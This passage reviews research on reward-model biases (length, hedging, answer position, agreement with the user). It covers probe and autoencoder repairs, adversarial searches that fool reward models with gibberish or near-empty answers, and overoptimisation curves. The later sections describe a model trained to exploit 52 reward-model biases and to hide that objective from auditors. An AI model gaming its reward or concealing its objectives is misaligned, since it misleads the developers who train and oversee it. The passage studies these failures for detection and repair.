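DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% score came from a preference for long text. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against long answers, instead penalised correct solutions for being wordy, by 25 points in the AllenAI model's case. Some of the penalty may be justified because the expanded solutions contain padding, but padding shouldn't make a correct solution score below a wrong one.

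The readability scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Length was hardest to read in DeBERTa, where removing it had the largest effect. It was almost perfectly readable in both Llama models, but removing it recovered 19 points for one and a statistically insignificant 2 points for the other. In the second model, the verbose rewrites may have raised the reward on some problems and lowered it on others. Removing a single direction that represents the average difference cannot undo such mixed effects.

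The repair also helped less in practice than these figures suggest. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, removing a length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

A direction learned from mathematics may not suit other prompts. On RewardBench2, removing such a direction cut DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as the edit reducing an over-correction, as intended. But if the AllenAI model penalises wordiness only in mathematics, the same edit would unduly raise the rewards for long answers to other prompts.

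### Hedging

To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The models also mostly preferred a confident mistake to a hedged one. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, Skywork Llama 8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

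Removing the hedging direction reduced the accuracy penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It also revealed a useful signal that the bias had hidden. Before the removal, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer in about 99% of cases on the MMLU knowledge test, whether or not it could answer the question itself. Afterwards, it did so in 65% of cases when it had ranked the plain answers correctly and in 34% when it had not.

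The probe and these tests used the same hedging phrase, so the result might have been specific to that wording. Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases in RewardBench2 where the removal had changed which response won. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty the responses expressed on a ten-point scale, and the new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The effect carried over to ordinary responses, though it was modest.

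Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, but one Skywork model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. If all score differences shrank in that proportion, the effect on policy training would be the same as making β almost four times as large, unless the developer lowered β to compensate.

A related experiment shows that removing confidence directions can destroy useful information. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence on the questions it could answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between favoured confidence and accuracy from 0.182 to 0.386. For Skywork Llama 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129, while removing only half of the component left it almost unchanged, at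 0.353. Stated confidence was evidently a proxy in the Qwen model but partly a legitimate signal in the Llama model.

### Answer position

The same study tested whether a reward depends on where the correct answer appears in a list of options in the prompt. When the researchers moved the correct answer among positions A to D, DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, compared with 7.6 to 17.2 for the newer models. The effect was much weaker on MMLU, at 0.8 to 5.3 points for the newer models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a list, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the other models tended to favour the first.

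Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's position bias from 27.7 to 4.3, but it only reduced the smallest Skywork model's from 17.2 to 16.0. A classifier could read position from the Skywork model's activations quite well (0.889), but could hardly do so after one direction was removed from them (0.511). Removing the feature that the classifier could read therefore left most of the model's bias in place.

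### Agreement with the user

Some questions came with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12." Fein and colleagues kept the questions that a reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models sided with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
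|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa's figures may reflect general confusion more than deference, because it agreed with correct suggestions no more often than with wrong ones. That explanation does not fit the AllenAI model, which accepted almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones.

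The researchers then built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user, and removed the probe's direction. They measured how often a model gave in to a wrong suggestion and how often a correct suggestion rescued it on a question it would otherwise have got wrong. Across 20 pairings of five models with four question sets, giving in became less common in 17, but rescues also became less common in 18. For Skywork Qwen 8B on the BigBench reasoning tasks, giving in fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and rescues from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, rescues fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while giving in rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

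This trade-off is hard to avoid. An edit could preserve just the useful agreement only if the activations indicated when the user is right. But a reward model with that information would often score the answer correctly without relying on agreement with the user.

### Simple and entangled biases

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two classes. They call length, hedging and position low-complexity, because removing one or a few directions substantially reduces the bias in at least some models. They call agreement with the user and the preference for particular models' styles high-complexity, because these features are entangled with things the reward should take into account. In the two-dimensional example, if a correct answer differs from a wrong one by (0.8, −0.6), the difference is perpendicular to the length probe, so removing the length direction leaves it unchanged.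 If the difference is (0.6, 0.8), it is parallel to the probe, so removing the length direction eliminates it.

As further evidence for the split, the researchers checked how well a classifier could read each feature before and after they removed the one direction that best separated the examples. The ranges cover the five reward models:

| Distinction | Readability before | Readability after |
|---|---|---|
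| Verbose or concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Style of particular models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a correct suggestion | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

This evidence only partly supports the split. Probes initially read style less accurately than length, but removing one direction brings both about equally close to chance. The values in the last row are low because the activations barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement it compares. Agreement in general could still lie along a single direction, and removing that direction would then harm both kinds, as it did in the experiment. The split is therefore a better guide to which biases a simple edit can repair than to how a reward model represents them. It can also differ between models, as it does for stated confidence.

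All these probes start with pairs of examples that differ in a feature someone has chosen. Researchers can therefore use them to locate a suspected proxy and test its effect, but not to find one that nobody suspected.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder may get around this limit, because it learns its components from activations without a list of features. Movva and colleagues trained one on text embeddings with only 32 components, while those trained on a language model's activations often have tens of thousands. In both cases, researchers label the components from the texts that activate them.

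Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such components into a new reward model called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above it and trained the rest on preference data, keeping the autoencoder's encoder fixed. The reward is

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ,

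where zᵢ is the activity of component i and wᵢ is its weight. For the larger version, the sum has about 65,000 terms, of which at most 192 are non-zero for any response. The gap between readable and used features disappears here, since each component's contribution to the reward is simply zᵢwᵢ.

This design could reveal an unsuspected proxy if, for example, a component with a large positive weight turned out to respond to exclamation marks. The examples in the paper instead concern content, such as calculations (positive weight) and harmful advice (negative weight), and the experiments do not test whether SARM can expose an unknown proxy. The component labels may also hide proxies. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted component "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A reward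 for that line would be a surface proxy. SARM can explain only its own rewards, so a developer needs another method to examine an existing reward model.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing reward models and a public autoencoder for the language model they were built on. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers with Markdown formatting and copies with the same words but no formatting. The researchers looked for autoencoder components that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, chose the ten best from the first ten layers, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

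This was tested on RM-Bench with six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons, where the bad answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones and by 1.0 when the styles matched. This is the expected pattern if the models relied less on style. The individual components also make sense, and most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label was about sections "highlighting key features or attributes of items", so a search of the labels for bold text would have missed it.

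Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is necessary because a simpler edit failed. They subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, and overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%. For one Skywork model, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard comparisons and fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy ones, so the model had switched to favouring plain answers whether or not they were right. This edit subtracts the same amount from every response, including those without any formatting. The projection that Fein and colleagues used might have done better, because it removes only as much of the direction as each response contains.

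SteerRM locates named features only. It also worked for politeness, but again the researchers chose the feature and wrote pairs for it.

### Individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a method called CIRM, which needs neither an autoencoder nor rewritten pairs. CIRM measures five features of ordinary responses: length, paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and overlap with the words of the prompt. It then finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively, and fixes them at their median values so that they no longer vary between answers. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

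CIRM's effects were small and mixed. On the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while simply subtracting a length penalty raised it to 85.1%. But the penalty made FsfairX less accurate when the better answer was longer, and CIRM did not.

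Correlation may be a poor way to choose the neurons, because it finds those that carry information about length, whether or not the reward depends on them. A neuron that tracks how thorough an answer is would also correlate with length. CIRM cannot discover proxies beyond the five features on its list, and Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well the approach extends to others.

### Susceptibilities to training data

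A September 2026 method looks for the training pairs that produce a bias instead of the activations that carry it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate how a reward model's loss on a benchmark would change if one training pair counted for more. They call this quantity a susceptibility. To estimate it without retraining the model for every pair, they sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model and calculate

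χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is a version's loss on the benchmark, ℓ is its loss on the training pair, L is its average training loss, and Cov is the covariance across versions. χ is positive if the versions that fit a pair unusually well tend to do badly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Giving that pair more weight should then make the trained model worse at those comparisons.

The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs. They then solved for the weights that should raise the loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the hard ones, and retrained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped their preferred and rejected responses. Over five runs, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and fell by 14.0 points on the easy ones. For chat prompts, the two accuracies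 ended up almost equal, at 65.9% and 65.5%, so the more elaborate style no longer gave an advantage on average. For code, neither accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the retrained model, so the gain is probably larger than it would be on a fresh benchmark.

This method needs a benchmark that already measures the bias, but it does not need paired examples of a feature. The weights can show what a benchmark result depends on. RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, but the intervention mainly targeted length. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no relation to formatting.

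The weights also helped to explain an unexpected drop in accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on the easy comparisons for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced the drop largely to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. These pairs train the reward model to favour length, but they also train it to favour answering harmless requests, so reducing their weight weakens both preferences.

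### Autoencoders compared with simpler probes

The case for autoencoders depends on whether their components reveal more than an ordinary probe does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, using the activations of general language models. It tested whether choosing the best probe on validation data gave better results when autoencoder probes were added to five ordinary kinds. Adding them slightly lowered average performance when data was plentiful, and gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary ones with mislabelled data and often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

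Deleting a component may not fully switch off a proxy, because the component may cover only some forms of what it seems to represent. A component for "living room" identified the phrase almost perfectly in English (0.99 on the readability scale above) but poorly after translation into French (0.64). A component that seems to represent flattery might likewise miss some ways of flattering.

The study also uncovered a cue that nobody had named in advance. On a task of telling AI-written text from human text, a single autoencoder component scored 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at how the texts ended and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe revealed the cue too. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.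 The discovery came from checking which texts activated a classifier, which does not require an autoencoder.

There is little evidence from reward models specifically. An autoencoder component did point to a planted proxy in one audited model. But Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried sparse autoencoders without success before their automated search found the bias towards triple spaces. That bias would have been hard to find with any method that labels components by the responses that activate them, because none of the sampled responses contained triple spaces.

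## Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Adversarial testing looks for responses that the reward model scores highly, then checks whether they are bad. A search succeeds if it finds a response that the reward model scores above another response to the same prompt, even though a judge prefers the other one.

Scoring a response takes little compute, so a search can try many of them. It is harder to confirm that a high-scoring response is bad. A program can check the answers to some tasks, and some responses are so empty that they are obviously bad. Otherwise, researchers rely on people or another model to judge.

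Searches also differ in how far they can raise the reward. The weakest method scores a fixed list of very short answers. Stronger methods pick the best of many samples, steer a response token by token, or train a policy against the reward model.

### One-token and near-empty answers

It can be feasible to search every possible answer when answers are limited to a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

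Even two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. "Homosexuals" came second to last in the Llama-based ranking. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur mostly in the rejected responses of the training data. If so, the mere mention of a group would be a proxy for harmful content.

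This search has no success rate, because a high score for a one-word answer to a question of taste is not in itself an error. The researchers instead compared the rankings with outside measures such as word frequency. After they controlled for how positive a word is, more common words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest" thing, two for the "best" thing and eight for the "worst". "Greatest" and "best" mean nearly the same thing, yet the counts differ, so the effect on positive prompts is probably weak. The researchers aimed to describe reward models and did not test whether retraining removes these preferences.

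Scoring every possible response becomes impractical once responses are two tokens long. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion pairs, which would take about 190 days to score at 1,000 per second.

Researchers can still test short responses that they choose by hand. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested AI judges with ten near-empty responses that contain no answer, so any credit is a mistake. Punctuation alone won credit from GPT-4o in up to 35% of cases. A stock phrase that announces reasoning but supplies none won credit from two open models of about 70 billion parameters in 60% to 90% of cases. The researchers also trained their own judge models, which gave these responses credit far less often, so training can reduce the problem, at least for known phrases.

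### The best of N samples

Best-of-N selection also works as a test if researchers check the quality of the highest-scoring response. The policy itself writes every candidate, and a larger N makes the search stronger.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show which responses such a test examines. Let u be a response's rank by reward among all possible responses to a prompt, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The chance that all N samples fall below u is uᴺ, and its derivative gives the distribution of the winner's rank. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

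V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

In best-of-N sampling with N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by reward model score. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about these responses.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Wrong answers can win if their scores vary more, even when both groups' scores are normally distributed. Suppose half of the answers are right, and their rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, and the best of two samples is right 59% of the time, up from 50% for a single sample. But among answers with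 rewards above 4, wrong ones outnumber right ones by 17 to 1, and the best of 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same programming benchmark, the four responses the reward model ranked highest were correct less often than the average response. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, picking the top-ranked of 32 programs gave an accuracy 17 percentage points below that of a random pick. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when picking from two programs and was 6 points lower when picking from 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the quality of the top-ranked responses at predicting where sampling fewer responses would help, so standard benchmarks can provide some warning.

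A clean result applies only to the N that the researchers tested. If a defect affects only the top 0.1% of responses, the highest-scoring response is one of them 3% of the time at N = 32 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

The way researchers present a response to the reward model can also cause a failure. In another experiment, on mathematics problems, accuracy did not decline significantly when a reward model called Tulu received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Masking the question but keeping its place in the conversation did not reproduce the drop, so the change in format may have caused it.

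### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

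They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, that divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula with data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it also held up to N = 60,000.

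Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-N quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at N = 64, the gain disappears at about 890,000 samples. Best-of-N can therefore need hundreds of thousands of samples to expose a failure that reinforcement learning might reach in an ordinary run. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores.

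Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to features that stop indicating quality outside the training data. Their example is length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. The curve shows that reward and quality no longer rise together, but it does not identify the feature responsible.

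Direct preference optimisation and similar methods show the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline, which suggests that length was not the only cause.

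*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) examines how the peak of the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The study trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain in gold score grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

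Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The logarithm comes from the expected maximum of that many normal draws. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can still raise the reward but cannot raise this limit on true quality.

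### Guided rewriting

Best-of-N chooses among complete responses, but a search can also choose each token as a response is written. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) takes a language model's five most probable next tokens at each step and uses the reward model to score the text so far with each one added. The search then chooses a token based on both this score and the token's probability, which is included to keep the text fluent.

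The search looked for bad responses with high rewards by taking a model trained on preference data with swapped labels and steering it towards high reward. It looked for good responses with low rewards by steering a normally trained model towards low reward. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the results to check that steering had not made good responses bad or bad responses good. The search found undervalued good responses more reliably than random edits or prompts based on known features, but it had no clear advantage over these simpler methods in finding overvalued bad responses.

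Pathmanathan and Huang then added about 10% more training data, in the form of corrected pairs, and retrained the reward model. On average, the new model's accuracy fell less than the original's when they padded the test responses, misspelled harmful words or repeated harmful phrases, but not when they used capital letters. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which are small changes for tests of 512 pairs.

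### Training a policy to find failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to fool a reward model. A second reward model helped to identify bad responses. If the target's score R₁ was above its average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the policy earned

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ was between 8 and 12. Otherwise it earned a much lower reward. The policy therefore learned to write responses that the target scored well and the second model scored very badly.

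People and two AI judges then compared these responses with ordinary ones. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the target scored the adversarial response higher but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The last column shows the result for a policy trained for too long on the target's reward.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
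| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each human figure is based on about 50 comparisons, but the advantage over the overtrained policy is far too large to be due to chance. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, a developer relying on the Llama judge would have estimated it at 24% instead of 83%. That reward model's failures included nonsense in the middle of long responses, which the judge may have overlooked.

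The other two reward models had different weaknesses. Skywork Gemma 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and Nemotron 340B gave high scores to responses without punctuation. Responses that fooled one reward model rarely fooled another.

Bukharin and colleagues built their own reward models and retrained them with about 1,000 added pairs in which an ordinary response beat an adversarial one. After two rounds of search and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, but their peak quality rose only slightly in a test with a gold reward model. Adding more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Although the final search failed, a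 different search might still succeed.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed the requirement that responses be readable. They attacked a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on RewardBench2. The model gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5. The trained search produced gibberish that averaged 43.8, and all 800 of its responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Against a related reward model built on Qwen, 93% scored higher. The researchers did not need a judge because anyone can see that these responses are bad. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5 on the first model, so that model does not simply overvalue unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on such examples to future work.

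### From a list of failures to a named proxy

A response that fools a reward model usually has many features, and its score does not show which of them mattered. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. A response suggesting dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins scored 0.73. The search produced a rambling refusal, full of spelling mistakes, that scored −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this failure to verbosity, but the reward model may equally have penalised the spelling or the refusal. They acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

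To identify a proxy, researchers have to find a feature that many failures share and then test it separately. Nemotron 340B gave high scores to unpunctuated responses, and an easy test would be to have a program delete the punctuation from several hundred ordinary answers without changing a word. If the average reward rises but a judge doesn't prefer the edited answers, missing punctuation is a proxy, and the average rise is its bias strength. If the reward doesn't rise, something else in the adversarial responses must have caused the high scores. The search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy doesn't have to work back from failures to a feature, because it starts with described features.

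Some failures may have no simple feature behind them. When Zhang and colleagues cut off the last eighth of one set of gibberish responses, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. The high scores evidently did not come from particular fragments that added a fixed amount each time they appeared.

A policy in normal training is also very unlikely to produce such text. Suppose the starting model gives each of the 2,048 tokens in a gibberish response a probability of 1%. The response's log probability is then about −9,400. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 26.3 over GPT-5's answers adds 26.3/β to this log probability. One such response could become common only if β were below about 0.003, less than a tenth of the 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues trained their search with no KL penalty.

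Searching for the worst failures can also miss the proxies that policies exploit in practice. When Bukharin and colleagues overtrained a policy in the ordinary way, it often wrote good responses with quirks such as excessive formatting. A developer would want to find such quirks, but only 1.3% of the policy's responses to test prompts met the strict definition of a successful attack, which required a very low gold score. Pathmanathan and Huang faced a similar trade-off. When they let their search choose from ten or more tokens instead of five, it found more overvalued responses, but the responses were less readable.

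Measuring known features during ordinary training is a more direct way to find such habits. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after reinforcement learning. Its responses became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%. Citations, jargon and length are therefore plausible proxies. But *Better Call Reward* calls the behaviour "strategic abstention" in its subtitle, so the model may have raised its reward partly by avoiding definite answers. Adding only citations to existing answers and rescoring them would show whether citations by themselves raised the reward.

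## Tests with a proxy planted in advance

The automated search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy confirmed ten biases in one reward model, but nobody knows how many it missed. A method's detection rate is the share of existing proxies that it finds, and for an ordinary model the total is unknown. Running two different searches gives a rough estimate of that total. If each finds ten proxies and five are on both lists, multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations, gives a total of 20. But the formula is reliable only if every proxy is equally easy to find. Two searches that both look for telltale words will find mostly the same proxies and miss others, such as an overconfident tone, so the estimate will be too low.

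Researchers test detection methods by building a proxy into a model and checking whether a method finds it. These tests measure misses better than false alarms, because the model keeps any proxies it had already learned. If a method reports something other than the planted proxy, it may be wrong, or it may have found a real proxy that nobody had noticed.

### Formatting biases added to a reward

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used planted biases to test the first step of their search, in which a language model reads scored responses and proposes features. They chose three features that a program can recognise: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", Markdown section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They then made two versions of an ordinary reward model's scores. A response with the feature gained b points in one version and lost b points in the other, so the two versions simulated a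 biased reward model and a judge who disagrees with it. They added random noise to both versions to represent everything else that affects a score.

For the affirmative opening, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy kept b fixed and varied the noise. The language model could still propose the feature when the signal was very weak. If b is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the injected amounts alone would put a response with the feature above one without it only 56% of the time, which is hard to notice in a handful of answers. The researchers infer that the language model also proposes features that don't separate high scores from low ones. It may have named "Sure" because this opening is a well-known chatbot habit. If so, the success rate partly measures how easy a feature is to guess, and would be lower for something as odd as triple spaces.

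The second experiment varied how common the feature was in the sampled responses. Success was highest when a middling share of them contained it, probably because the language model needs examples of both kinds to compare. If it sees four answers to a prompt and a share p of all answers has the feature, the chance that the four include both kinds is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 88% when p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.02 or 0.98.

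Each success rate comes from only ten runs. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The test also leaves out the later steps of the search, which uncovered the bias towards triple spaces. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that their search probably didn't miss any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for features like these three, which have a fixed form and appear often in ordinary answers.

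### A policy trained to exploit 52 biases

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which turned this kind of test into a game. One group trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, and auditors who did not know the objective tried to uncover it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released the result.

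The training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as favouring film recommendations, needless decimal places and a country's population in brackets. The second stage taught the model to exploit these biases. In the replication, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many applicable biases each answer exploited, and used direct preference optimisation to favour the answers with the highest counts. The third stage trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

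The researchers left all examples of five of the biases out of the second stage. The model still came to exploit those five more often, although it had encountered them only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general habit of producing whatever the documents said reward models favour. Training it to imitate the high-scoring answers did not make it exploit the held-out biases more often.

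In the original game, three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used several techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) singles out sparse autoencoders, which teams used to inspect the components that were active in the model. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and none of them can repeat the test because they now know the answer.

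AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and read its activations. The agent won the game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. Both win rates may be inflated because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game. The training data also included documents that describe the biases outright, a clue that an auditor of an ordinary model would rarely have.

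### What the replication found and left open

After the final stage of training, an automated questioner got almost no admissions from the replicated model in 100 conversations, even when the researchers told the questioner which biases to ask about. Two indirect methods revealed nothing in 100 attempts each. One has the model write the user's next message, which had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model. The other has the model continue a third-person text about the assistant, which had worked in 11.4%. At a true rate of 1.2%, there is about a 30% chance that 100 samples reveal nothing, so the first method's failure doesn't indicate a difference between the models. The second method's failure does, since a rate of 11.4% would almost never produce 100 failures.

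These methods all try to get the model to reveal its objective. The proxies remained visible because the model kept exploiting the biases in ordinary answers at about the same rate. An auditor who thought to count film recommendations would therefore still have found one of the dozens of habits, but not their common cause.

A sparse autoencoder gave a hint of that cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues added up the activity of each of its components over the prompts in their preference data and examined the 20 most active. One of these was active when the model recommended films, added pointless decimals, or urged the user to vote, and it also responded to the documents that described the biases. The autoencoder was a public one for the original Llama model, so an auditor would not need to train a special one.

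Someone who did not know the answer would find the component harder to recognise. In the original Llama model it responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry, and also to text about machine learning, so someone labelling it from those examples would not connect it to reward models. The researchers did not run an auditing game and are unsure whether the component would have helped a team in one. Switching it off and counting the film recommendations again would show whether it causes the behaviour.

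### Biases added to a judge

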